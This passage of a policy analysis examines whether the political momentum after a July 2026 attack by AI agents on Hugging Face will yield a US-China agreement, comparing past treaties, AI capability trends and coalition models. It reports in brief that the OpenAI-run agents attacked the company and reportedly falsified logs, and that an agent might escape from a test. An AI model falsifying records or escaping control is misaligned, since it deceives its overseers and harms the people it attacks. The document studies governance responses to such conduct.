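Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, made a different objection at the Security Council. When his staff tried to use closed American models to defend themselves in July, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open-weight model from China. Delangue concluded that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. His company has a commercial interest in open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic have one in closed models and in safety rules that well-funded developers can most easily meet.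 But his account is a serious problem for anyone who wants to restrict open-weight models, because the company that was attacked says it needed one to defend itself.

Pakistan told the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Many developing countries have more reason to worry about being cut off from AI than about attacks by agents they do not operate. The new organisation also gives China a second forum for proposing rules.

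Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, neither government will want to freeze the current ranking. The joint guardrails Trump announced in November would go beyond the limit McGuire describes if the two governments ever wrote them down.

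Calls for much stricter limits also continued. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the risk of humanity losing control of AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and said that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, which "can't wait until 2027". Her post shows that the alarm had reached elected politicians, but posting on social media takes much less political effort than drafting a bill that other members will support.

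### Signs of momentum over five months

If public attention to the July attack had faded as it does after air accidents, it would have fallen below 1 per cent of its peak before Trump and Xi met in September. It probably declined less smoothly because new incidents kept appearing. Anthropic disclosed its cases in late July and September, METR published its findings in August, and OpenAI announced further trouble in September. Each gave journalists and officials a reason to return to the subject.

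Within about a week in November, an outage affected hundreds of millions of Microsoft users, and a nationwide halt to air travel disrupted more than 18,000 flights. Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that companies had probably caused the failures by rushing to fix software flaws, which advanced AI tools now help them find. The top US intelligence official said the outages were separate, uncoordinated technical failures (The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026)). Unlike the July attack, the outages disrupted a great many people's lives. Trump announced the joint guardrails within days of the outages, a day after his administration replaced the national cyber director.

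President Trump's public statements changed over this period. In late September he said that the Justice Department was the only guardrail he needed. At the APEC summit in November he called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it", and a day later he promised guardrails with China. This suggests willingness to act was increasing four months after the attack. But Trump says many things that do not become policy, and the outages, his party's midterm defeat and his wish to present the trip as a success could each have influenced him.

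The usual signs of political momentum were mixed. Presidents and a treasury secretary handled the US-China talks, a very high rank for a subject that had slipped down the agenda at the Paris and New Delhi summits. The deadlines were easy to meet or had not yet arrived. Between September and November, the obligations expanded from reporting incidents to human control of military decisions, but they became less definite. The September channel appears in a White House fact sheet, while the main evidence for the military understanding is what Bessent told a television interviewer.

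In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. A new body is good evidence of political attention by Peters and Hogwood's measure. But its task is to coordinate federal work to keep America's lead in AI. The force could therefore outlast the alarm and still do little for an international agreement. Sean Cairncross, the cyber director who lost his job, had implemented the June order on early access to models and had sometimes clashed with colleagues and companies over how to increase oversight without heavy regulation. His permanent successor will need Senate approval.

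Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. They have accused the administration of explaining the outages too slowly and of sometimes deferring too much to technology companies. The change of control could open another policy window, in Kingdon's terms, on a known date. At the midterms, voters from both parties also opposed unlimited growth in data centres. Much of their anger concerns noise and pollution near their homes, so it may lead to local restrictions on building without creating any support for an agreement with China.

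Other events competed for attention throughout. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also had to discuss trade, Taiwan, Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and they met President Putin about nuclear risks on the same trip. Much of the autumn's AI news covered a scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. The scandal probably made chip sales to China harder to defend in Washington, although Bessent said it did not come up between the presidents.

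Five months is too short to tell whether the momentum will last. Renewed alarm makes it impossible to know how quickly interest would have faded after the July attack alone. Governments have also not yet asked anyone to give up anything substantial for an international agreement, so they have not reached the stage that looked most dangerous in Downs's account, when people learn what a solution would require of them. The companies did give up something substantial when they paused, but they did so voluntarily. The accord's first deadline falls after these five months, and the incident channel has not yet been tested by an incident that one government would prefer to hide.

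### What to expect from the Miami G20

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, will meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a Miami resort owned by President Trump's family (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026)). Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be Trump and Xi's fourth meeting of the year.

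The summit's agenda leaves little room for limits on AI. The United States has cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks and centred the meeting on deregulation, energy and new technology, treating AI mainly as a field for innovation (NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). An agreement on guardrails is more likely to come from the separate meeting between Trump and Xi. They also have to settle the tariff cuts and decide what happens to a trade truce that expires 26 days after the summit ends.

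The G20 opens 154 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Governments took almost exactly as long to adopt the two conventions that followed the Chernobyl accident, but by the same stage they had finished drafts. Trump announced the joint guardrails on 20 November but did not say when drafting would start.

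## Why momentum lasted in some cases and faded in others

Governments adopted the first conventions after Chernobyl much faster than they adopted the Montreal Protocol, but they have since strengthened the protocol far more than those conventions. A fast response to an incident is therefore a poor guide to whether political momentum will last.

| Case and starting event | First agreement | First treaty or binding amendment | Entry into force | Consents needed | Cost of the duties | Five years after the event |
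|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban: end of the Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 8 months (hotline) | 9 months | 11 months | 3 named states | Moderate: tests move underground | Parties no longer test in the atmosphere, but there is no wider ban |
| Nuclear accidents: Chernobyl, April 1986 | 5 months | 5 months | 6 months | Any 3 states | Low: warn others and share data | No talks yet on binding safety rules |
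| Ozone: paper on the Antarctic hole, May 1985 | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 11 states with two-thirds of consumption | High for producers: halve CFC use | Parties are six weeks from agreeing to end CFC use |
| Pandemics: WHO's emergency declaration, January 2020 | 4.3 years (health regulations) | 4.3 years | 5.6 years | None after adoption, but states can opt out | Moderate; the disputed sharing duties would cost more | Amendments not yet in force, Pandemic Agreement unfinished |
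| AI summits: release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 11 months (Bletchley Declaration) | None on frontier AI | None | No ratification; 28 countries and the EU agreed | Very low: study risks and meet again | Not reached until November 2027 |
| Attack by AI agents, July 2026 | 74 days (US-China incident channel) | None | None | 2 governments | Very low so far | Not reached until July 2031 |

The quickest steps required the least from governments. The hotline, the notification convention and the incident channel needed two or three states to agree, and mainly required them to pass on information. The test ban and the ozone treaty took longer than their starting dates suggest, because diplomats had already worked on both for years before then.

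### Testing the explanations

Six conditions often appear in explanations of why an incident leads to an agreement: an existing forum, an already drafted text, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, a ready solution, and governments with aligned interests.

The IAEA, the UN Environment Programme and WHO each gave governments a forum for negotiation. WHO's members still needed more than four years, so a forum alone is not enough for a quick agreement. No established forum had authority over frontier AI, and neither AI case has produced a binding limit. These two cases are only weak evidence that a large group of states needs a forum to reach a binding agreement.

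Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the British policy institute Chatham House, argue that crises speed up existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. They attribute the poor international response to COVID-19 partly to WHO's lack of enforcement powers. But the IAEA had no power to enforce safety rules in 1986 either, so this cannot explain why its members moved so much faster than WHO's. They also conclude that the pandemic produced little or no lasting international architecture. That seems too harsh, since the amended health regulations now bind most countries.

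A drafted text saves time, as it did for the test ban and the notification convention, but it can still take years to lead to an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a full American-led draft on HFCs existed well before governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016. A draft therefore helps governments that already want an agreement, but does little to persuade reluctant ones.

A clear cause can help governments reach an agreement after an incident, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 made cooperation harder, while the Soviet explanation of Chernobyl made it easier. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had strong evidence of what caused the ozone hole, and the attack of July 2026 was explained quickly but has led to no binding agreement.

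Fallout, ozone loss and the coronavirus all threatened many countries, so harm across borders does not distinguish the successful cases from the others. But the contrast between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl is the best evidence that it matters. Wilkinson and colleagues think the harm should also affect all major powers equally, so that none can gain an advantage or blame the rest. That would help, but the ozone fund shows that payments can make up for unequal concern.

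The last two conditions, a ready solution and aligned interests, are hard to separate because they varied together across all six cases. When a cheap solution existed, few governments had a strong reason to refuse it.

Comparisons within a single case are more informative, because the incident and the period stay the same. Governments agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents long before they agreed on reactor safety. They banned atmospheric nuclear tests but not underground ones, and they have agreed on the health regulations but not yet on sharing pathogens. In each case they first accepted the part that required them to give up less or that they could check without inspectors. The IAEA already had safety codes and negotiators already had drafts of a comprehensive test ban, so the lack of a text does not explain the first two delays.

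The best of the six explanations is therefore how the cost of the duties compares with what each government expects to gain. But this explanation can easily become circular, since an observer can always say, once governments sign, that their interests were aligned. To test it, researchers would have to estimate costs and benefits before the negotiations ended, for instance by counting the companies affected and checking the price of substitutes.

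Six cases are too few to settle why momentum lasted or faded. If each of the six conditions is either present or absent, they can combine in 64 ways, and the cases show at most six of these. COVID-19 helps to separate the effect of a forum from that of a drafted treaty, because WHO already existed but the Pandemic Agreement had not been drafted. The ozone case separates the effect of a clear cause from those of the other conditions. No case had a cheap solution without aligned interests, or the reverse, so their effects cannot be separated.

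### The incidents nobody studies

Researchers seldom study incidents that led nowhere, so the conditions for success look more powerful than they are. Suppose 10 of 50 incidents led to agreements, all in fields that already had a forum. A researcher who studied only those 10 would think a forum was nearly decisive. But if 30 of the 40 failures also had a forum, only a quarter of the incidents in fields with a forum led to an agreement.

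These numbers are invented, but the table does have this bias, since all six of its cases led governments to agree on something. Three Mile Island and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, after which governments wrote no new treaty, correct it only slightly. Wilkinson and colleagues include COVID-19 and climate change as warnings, but they chose their three main cases to show different kinds of response, not to represent crises in general. Nobody has a full list of frightening incidents and their results, so we don't know how often an incident leads to an agreement.

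### Basel III, an agreement without a treaty

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators agreed on new rules for banks, known as Basel III, without negotiating a treaty. They worked through the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors from 27 jurisdictions set common standards. The rules mainly concern capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. According to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026), its decisions have no legal force, so each member has to write the standards into its own rules.

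Wilkinson and colleagues consider the response to the 2008 financial crisis a success because four conditions held at once: banks were failing in all the major economies, specialists understood how losses spread, institutions such as central banks already existed, and officials could use emergency powers to act quickly. Governments also made the G20 their main forum for economic coordination and created the Financial Stability Board to monitor the financial system. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, which probably made agreement easier but less fair.

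Regulators lost momentum when implementing the last part of Basel III, which they had agreed on in 2017. The committee moved the start date from January 2022 to January 2023 because of COVID-19 (JD Supra), but several large members missed the new date. The EU applied most of the rules from January 2025 but postponed those on trading risks to 2026 and then to 2027 (Mondaq). Britain published its final rules in January 2026 (KPMG). Most will apply from January 2027, and one part from January 2028.

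The United States, where the crisis began, still had no final rules on 1 December 2026. In July 2023, regulators proposed a strict version that they estimated would raise the affected banks' core capital requirements by 16 per cent. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9 per cent for the largest banks. The two figures cover different groups of banks, so they are only a rough measure of how far the regulators retreated.

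American regulators proposed another version of the bank capital rules in March 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) said that banks would still be able to absorb losses and that the earlier approach had overlapped with its stress tests. According to Freshfields, some of the retreat brought the proposal closer to the international standard, which the 2023 draft had exceeded. On 1 December the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected to finish the rules shortly but gave no date. She acknowledged that they were long overdue, according to Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*.

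The American delay spread to other countries. In January 2025 the Bank of England said it was waiting for "greater clarity" about American plans, according to GlobalCapital's *UK is wise to be a follower on regulation*, and the EU postponed its trading rules for similar reasons. Both feared that their banks would lose business if American banks faced looser rules.

Still, most members did what they had promised. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the revised rules on credit and operational risk were in effect in about 80 per cent of member jurisdictions. By March 2026 about 75 per cent had implemented the full set of outstanding reforms or were about to. These percentages count the United States as one jurisdiction among 27, although it has many of the world's largest banks.

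A treaty might have put more pressure on Washington, but the Senate might also have rejected it, as it did the comprehensive test ban. Regulators avoided a ratification fight by not using a treaty, but they had much the same fight over domestic rules nearly a decade after the 2017 agreement, when banks could concentrate on the details and few voters were watching.

### WannaCry and a solution at home

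In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to release them. It forced British hospitals to cancel appointments and cost the National Health Service £92 million, and by one estimate it cost about $8 billion worldwide. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Britain responded by centralising its handling of cyber emergencies, but that the attack led to very little international governance. Most of their evidence is British, so they can show less about how other countries responded.

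Several of the conditions for an agreement were present after the 2017 WannaCry attack. The harm crossed borders, and investigators later attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea. Microsoft had released a fix for the software flaw two months before the attack, so a solution was also ready. A security researcher stopped the program from spreading on the first evening by buying a web address.

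Wilkinson and colleagues say that international governance was minimal because no institution had jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms. That is only part of the explanation, because a group of UN experts had agreed on norms for state behaviour in cyberspace by 2015, two years before WannaCry. The attack may have strengthened support for those existing norms.

A more likely reason is that each country could protect itself by updating its own computers. A ready solution can therefore make an international agreement less likely if governments can use it without one another's help. The response to Three Mile Island was similar, since American regulators and companies could make most of the changes at home. The notification convention was different because countries depend on their neighbours to disclose accidents early.

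### Why momentum fades

Visible costs weakened momentum most in the Pandemic Agreement talks, where negotiators diluted or postponed the most expensive duties. The costs existed from the start, but they became harder to ignore once the text specified who would bear them, much as Downs predicted.

The clearest example of a competing event is COVID-19, which delayed Basel III by a year. Regulators and banks had more urgent work, although the case for safer banks had not changed. This was one of the milder causes of delay because the committee immediately set a new date. Such an interruption is more dangerous when an agreement has no implementation date.

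A change of government can weaken momentum, as the American refusal to sign the statement at the Paris AI summit shows. It can also help, as the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe did for the talks on reactor safety.

Organised opponents had their clearest success against the American version of Basel III. Zawya reports that American banks fiercely opposed it. Regulators announced broad changes to their proposal in September 2024, two months before Trump won the election, and his appointees continued the retreat. This timing helps to separate the banks' influence from the effect of the change of government. Bankers had an advantage over the public because they still cared about capital rules long after most voters had forgotten them.

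Momentum sometimes faded because a first agreement made the problem look solved. The 1963 test ban is the best example. This cause is the hardest to prove, because people rarely explain why they stopped campaigning.

These causes often reinforce one another. Once a draft shows which companies and ministries will pay, they have a reason to organise, and a new government may then listen to them.

### Devices that depend less on attention

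Treaty drafters can reduce the damage by deciding in advance what happens if governments lose interest.

| Device | What happens if governments lose interest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review dates, as in the Montreal Protocol | They still have to meet and consider new evidence | They can meet and change nothing |
| Tacit acceptance, as in maritime law | An amendment takes effect unless enough states object | Usually limited to technical rules |
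| Opt-out, as in the health regulations | A state is bound unless it refuses in time | A determined government can refuse |
| Provisional application | States apply the treaty while ratification is pending | A government can usually stop at short notice |

Maritime law shows how much it matters whether a government's silence counts as refusal or acceptance. Under the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, an amendment needed acceptance from two-thirds of the parties. The amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 never entered into force. The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical rules. An amendment to those rules now counts as accepted on a set date, normally two years after notice, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It enters into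 force six months later for every party that has not objected.

Governments used tacit acceptance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They adopted security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and the rules took effect about 19 months later, in July 2004. That was only slightly faster than the median of 1.86 years (about 22 months) in KEI's table, but the rules covered nearly all international merchant shipping as soon as they took effect. Tacit acceptance removes the wait for every parliament to approve technical changes, though governments must still agree on the original treaty and on each amendment.

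Provisional application helps sustain momentum before a new treaty enters into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows it if the negotiating states agree. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced that arrangement in 1995, so a temporary arrangement can last for decades. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents also let a state declare that it would apply the convention before it was formally bound.

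A government that applies a treaty provisionally can leave almost as easily as it joined. Russia, which had never ratified the Energy Charter Treaty, ended its provisional application in 2009. Legislators may also object if ministers carry out obligations that parliament has not approved.

These devices work best when the problem is inattention. They would have done little about the 1963 dispute over inspections, and would do little about today's dispute over vaccines, because in both cases governments have paid attention and disagreed.

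### What larger studies found

Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, looked for the features that predict whether governments will update a treaty. They examined 371 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015, each with at least three member states, and counted formal amendments, protocols and other additions. Governments had updated only 141, or 38 per cent, by the end of 2015. They never changed the 1977 ban on the hostile use of environmental modification, although new techniques have appeared since.

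The strongest predictor of treaty updates was a low rate of ratification among signatories. In the main model with controls, a treaty that none of its signatories had ratified would be updated at about 26 times the rate of one that all of them had ratified. Real treaties rarely differ that much, but the same estimate implies that a ten-point increase in the percentage of signatories that have not ratified is associated with a rate about 39 per cent higher. Laurens and colleagues suggest that a refusal to ratify shows other states what is wrong with the text. The ozone fund that helped bring in China and India fits this explanation well, but the comprehensive test ban does not, because its missing ratifications have not led governments to change its terms.

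Treaties were also updated more often when additional countries joined, and about twice as often when the text contained a procedure for amendments or additions. Regular meetings of governments had no significant effect in the main model, but the effect was significant when Laurens and colleagues excluded outliers or analysed protocols and amendments separately. In the separate analyses, treaties with such meetings gained protocols at 3.4 times the rate of other treaties and amendments at 4.6 times the rate. Committees for scientists, campaigners or other outsiders did not make updates more frequent.

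In the main model, treaties with more restrictions were updated more often than shallow ones, which is a reason for governments to be cautious about accepting a weak treaty in the hope of strengthening it later. This link disappeared when protocols and amendments were analyzed separately, so it is far from certain.

The study cannot show that regular meetings cause updates, because governments that expect to revise a treaty may be more likely to write regular meetings into it. It also counts changes without assessing whether they strengthened the treaty. Laurens and colleagues think their results cast doubt on theories that explain change mainly by dramatic events, but their model has no measure of such events. The results do show that a treaty's rules and membership help predict later changes.

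A treaty can survive and still achieve little. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises their study in the journal PNAS, which combined 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit on average. In these fields, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not.

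The finding that treaties generally need enforcement mechanisms to achieve their intended effects is discouraging for agreements like the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which relies on reports and peer review. The Montreal Protocol fits the finding better because it included trade restrictions against countries outside the treaty. However, an average can hide individual successes, and a lack of measurable benefit does not prove that a treaty did nothing. Researchers have evaluated only a small fraction of the more than 250,000 treaties, and it is especially hard to measure whether a treaty has prevented a rare disaster.

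The PNAS study also found the largest effects when measuring from the date of signature. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the effects were much smaller at ratification, and there were none at entry into force. Hoffman, who wrote that summary, thinks treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal. If so, signing a treaty soon after an incident could be valuable even if ratification takes years. But governments may sign when they have already decided to change their policies, so the treaty gets credit for changes they would have made anyway. A treaty that relies on penalties still has to enter into force, because its parties usually cannot impose them before then.

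## What changes when the technology moves fast and few companies build it

Developers release better frontier AI models every few months, so negotiators cannot assume that the technology will be much the same when a treaty takes effect, as diplomats could with reactors and CFCs. But only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable models. That gives negotiators an advantage over WHO's members, who had to find terms that nearly 200 governments could accept.

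### AI progress during a negotiation

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. METR uses more than one hundred tasks and times skilled people on most of them. It then estimates the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. A two-hour result refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though a model usually finishes them much faster.

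The doubling time is the time in which this task length doubles. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put it at about seven months since 2019, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* now puts it at roughly four. If the length doubles every d months, it grows over t months by a factor of

2^(t/d)

| Period | Months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
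|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl explosion to adoption of the first two conventions | 5 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| End of the Cuban missile crisis to the test ban's entry into force | 11 | 7 times | 3 times |
| Paper on the ozone hole to adoption of the Montreal Protocol | 28 | 128 times | 16 times |
| A year of talks plus the median wait in KEI's table | 34 | 360 times | 29 times |

Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, could manage 12-hour programming tasks, or about a day and a half of work. Multiplied by 128, that becomes about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work. On this trend, if diplomats began talks when Opus 4.6 was released, models could manage nine-month tasks by the time they signed an agreement.

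These figures extend a past trend and are not a forecast. Even the starting point is very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The top is 13 times the bottom, or about 15 months of progress at the four-month rate. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human completion times might lower the best models' results by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out anything from 0 to 60 per cent.

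Results also vary by subject. METR (2026) reports that the tasks models could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal company figures to estimate the length of research tasks that models complete at an 80 per cent success rate. His estimates are about nine minutes at Google and, after an upward adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests would be 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

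For a negotiation, though, the growth rate of task length matters more than its current level. If real tasks were always 33 times shorter than test tasks, they would still become 128 times as long in 28 months. So Naam's more important claim is that between June and October 2026, task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the trend. A few months of data from one company is limited evidence, but it comes from the kind of work that would speed up AI development.

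Other evidence suggests that progress is accelerating. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and concluded that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

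Negotiators cannot tell which of these rates will hold. Even at the older, slower rate, a treaty that took as long as the Montreal Protocol would apply to models that handle tasks 16 times as long as the tasks models could handle when talks began.

### What goes out of date

Legal definitions can become too narrow or turn out to be too broad. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, gives an example of each. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, which doesn't fit ships that steer themselves. A 1984 American computer crime law, read literally, threatened people with prison for sharing a password with a spouse. A treaty that defined frontier AI by today's models could likewise miss a dangerous new kind of system or cover ordinary software that nobody is worried about.

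Many proposals limit compute, the computing power used to train models, rather than describe the models themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine such a limit but treat it as only a rough stand-in for risk. Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a rate chosen for illustration, a developer could match a banned model after 28 months with a fifth of the compute. Companies can also improve a model after its main training run, which a limit on that run would not cover.

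Maas would rather regulate what AI can do than the techniques behind it. Such a rule should stay useful for longer, but somebody has to test whether a model has the ability in question, and METR's difficulties show how quickly models can become too capable for a test to measure. The treaty would need a permanent body that keeps writing harder tests. It would also need a quick way to change its limits, such as the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure.

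Lists of companies go out of date as well. DeepSeek was not among the sixteen companies that made safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and eight months later it released the model that alarmed American investors. Negotiators could cover any company that passes a threshold instead of naming companies, but then they would again have to choose a threshold that lasts.

Verification methods may be the hardest to keep current because they take years to build. One option is a secure processor attached to each AI chip that can record what the chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run across several sites. Groups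 of about 5,000 chips might together do a run that once needed a single huge data centre, so inspectors would have to watch many more places.

Governments' priorities can also change during the talks. Anton Leicht's essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before the July 2026 attack, uses the EU's AI Act as an example. Officials began it as a technical law on consumer products. Once AI became a political issue, though still a niche one, ministers and heads of government took over and reopened compromises they had not made, and the law almost failed. Leicht expects the same in international talks, where each country may revise its view of AI at a different time.

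### Whether new incidents renew attention

Fast progress could also help an agreement if it produces new incidents before governments have forgotten the last one. Between July and September 2026, the main disclosures about AI agents came roughly two to four weeks apart. The passing interest that Igarashi and colleagues measured after disasters mostly faded within about ten days. Incidents this far apart would therefore cause repeated peaks of attention without keeping it high in between. That may be enough for diplomacy, because officials mainly need occasions to raise the subject again.

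However, people may get used to incidents. Leicht thought the chance of a "wake-up call" was already falling as policymakers grew accustomed to AI progress. The autumn of 2026 is evidence against this so far, since presidents and a treasury secretary took up the subject. But five months is a short time, and the longer record from other fields is less encouraging. Searches for Ebola during the two later outbreaks peaked at about a twentieth of their 2014 level.

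People probably get used to gradual harms most easily. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such a problem doesn't start on a particular day, so a summit has no event to respond to, although the problem may affect far more people than the July attack did.

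A new incident can also shift negotiators' attention to a different danger. Leicht points out that talks that start on deepfakes or jobs and end on military uses will not go smoothly. Trump and Xi had moved on to military AI by the time they met in Shenzhen in November, before their governments had published rules for the incident channel.

So far there is more direct evidence that new AI incidents renew attention than that people stop reacting to them. Negotiators would still be unwise to rely on new incidents, because nobody controls when the next one happens, and one severe enough to reliably make governments respond would do a lot of harm.

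### Disputes over the cause

An incident gives governments less reason to act if they cannot agree that AI caused it. For example, officials and outside experts explained the November outages in the United States differently. The experts said companies caused the outages by rushing to fix flaws found with AI tools, and the outages are an argument for controlling AI only if that explanation is right.

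The July attack was easier to explain because OpenAI had run the agents and could examine its own records, even though the agents had reportedly falsified some logs. An attack with an open-weight model might leave no developer with any records. If the countries involved are rivals, the victim may also find it hard to tell whether an agent escaped from a test or was sent by a government.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that countries share intelligence and investigate incidents together, so they can announce a common finding. They suggest that the international network of AI safety institutes or the UN's scientific panel could review what went wrong. The institutes have the technical staff, but China is not in their network and would have little reason to accept a finding that blamed a Chinese company. The UN panel might be more acceptable, though it would need access to company records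 and has so far declined to recommend policies. Chesterman proposes a minimum rule that every AI system's actions should be traceable to a person, company or state. This rule would make investigations easier if developers could get it to work for open-weight models.

### Why a small number of developers could help

There is no world government to force states to keep a treaty, so each state must find it worthwhile to stay in. The economist Scott Barrett modeled such "self-enforcing" agreements in the 1990s to explain environmental treaties. A simple version of his model shows why these agreements are easier to sustain when only a few parties matter.

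Suppose that a party that restrains itself loses 1 and gives every party, including itself, a benefit of 0.4. No party would act alone, because it would lose 1 to gain 0.4. If two parties restrained themselves, each would receive 0.8, which is still less than its loss. If three did, each would receive 1.2, a net gain of 0.2, so three is the smallest group that benefits from an agreement.

Three is also the only stable size. If one of the three leaves, the other two are better off giving up restraint, so the agreement collapses and the party that left loses its 0.2. A fourth party would receive 0.6 as a member, but it already receives 1.2 outside the agreement from the others' restraint. A larger agreement would shrink for the same reason, as members left one by one until three remained.

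The size of the stable agreement doesn't depend on the total number of parties, so it has three members whether there are 5 developers or 190 states. But an agreement of three achieves a larger share of the possible gain when there are fewer parties. With 5 developers, members and free riders together gain 3 out of a possible 5, or 60 per cent. With 190 states, they gain 225 out of a possible 14,250, or under 2 per cent. The ozone negotiations were closer to the five-developer case, because a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs.

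### What the model leaves out

AI rivals mind a great deal if others get ahead while they show restraint, which Barrett's model leaves out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the belief that the first country to build an AI as capable as people could dominate the world. We can add rivalry to the example with an invented penalty, so that each party that restrains itself loses another 0.15 for every party that does not.

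| Capable developers | Members needed without rivalry | Members needed with rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 20 | 3 | 8 |

With five developers, the three members would now lose 0.3 because of the two outsiders, which is more than the 0.2 they gain, so a fourth developer has to join. When developers are rivals, the number of outsiders matters, and each additional capable developer makes an agreement harder.

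The size of the penalty depends on what governments think they would gain by winning. Rendall and colleagues argue that the winner might lose control of its own AI, which would make being first worth little. They also think China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence. If both governments came to agree with them, rivalry would be a much smaller obstacle. But AI is harder to count than missiles, and its capabilities are hard to assess, so each side may fear it is falling behind even when it is not.

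The number of capable developers is also growing. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. At the four-month doubling rate for task length, anyone with enough hardware could soon run a model that handles tasks about half as long as the leading models can. Far fewer organisations can train such a model from scratch, which still takes many specialised chips. A small agreement might therefore limit the training of new frontier models, but it could do little about the use of models already published.

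Another difficulty is that the developers are companies, not the states that would be parties to a treaty. Chesterman points out that private companies make many of the most important decisions, including what to build and when to release it. Governments still control markets and the supply of chips, so they could impose an agreement on their own companies. To do that well, they need to understand what the companies are doing, but they have far fewer resources. Wilkinson and colleagues write that major AI laboratories spend more in a week than the £100 million Britain first gave its AI Safety Institute to last two years.

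A small agreement also gives each member a veto. In the example, all three stay because the agreement would end if any one left, but each can also threaten to leave unless the others make concessions. An agreement on frontier AI would have to include both the United States and China, so either could stop it, just as any of the 44 states named in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can keep it from taking effect.

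### Preparing texts and triggers

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to settle a treaty's scope, main duties and methods of checking compliance before a crisis. The rest would come in separate modules, so leaders could choose those that fit the crisis. Governments would also agree on red lines, meaning kinds of AI risk they consider unacceptable. Crossing one would start a particular procedure, such as sharing threat reports if somebody used AI to design a biological weapon. At home, governments would give themselves emergency powers that take effect under conditions set in advance. These would let them temporarily restrict an AI system, subject to court review.

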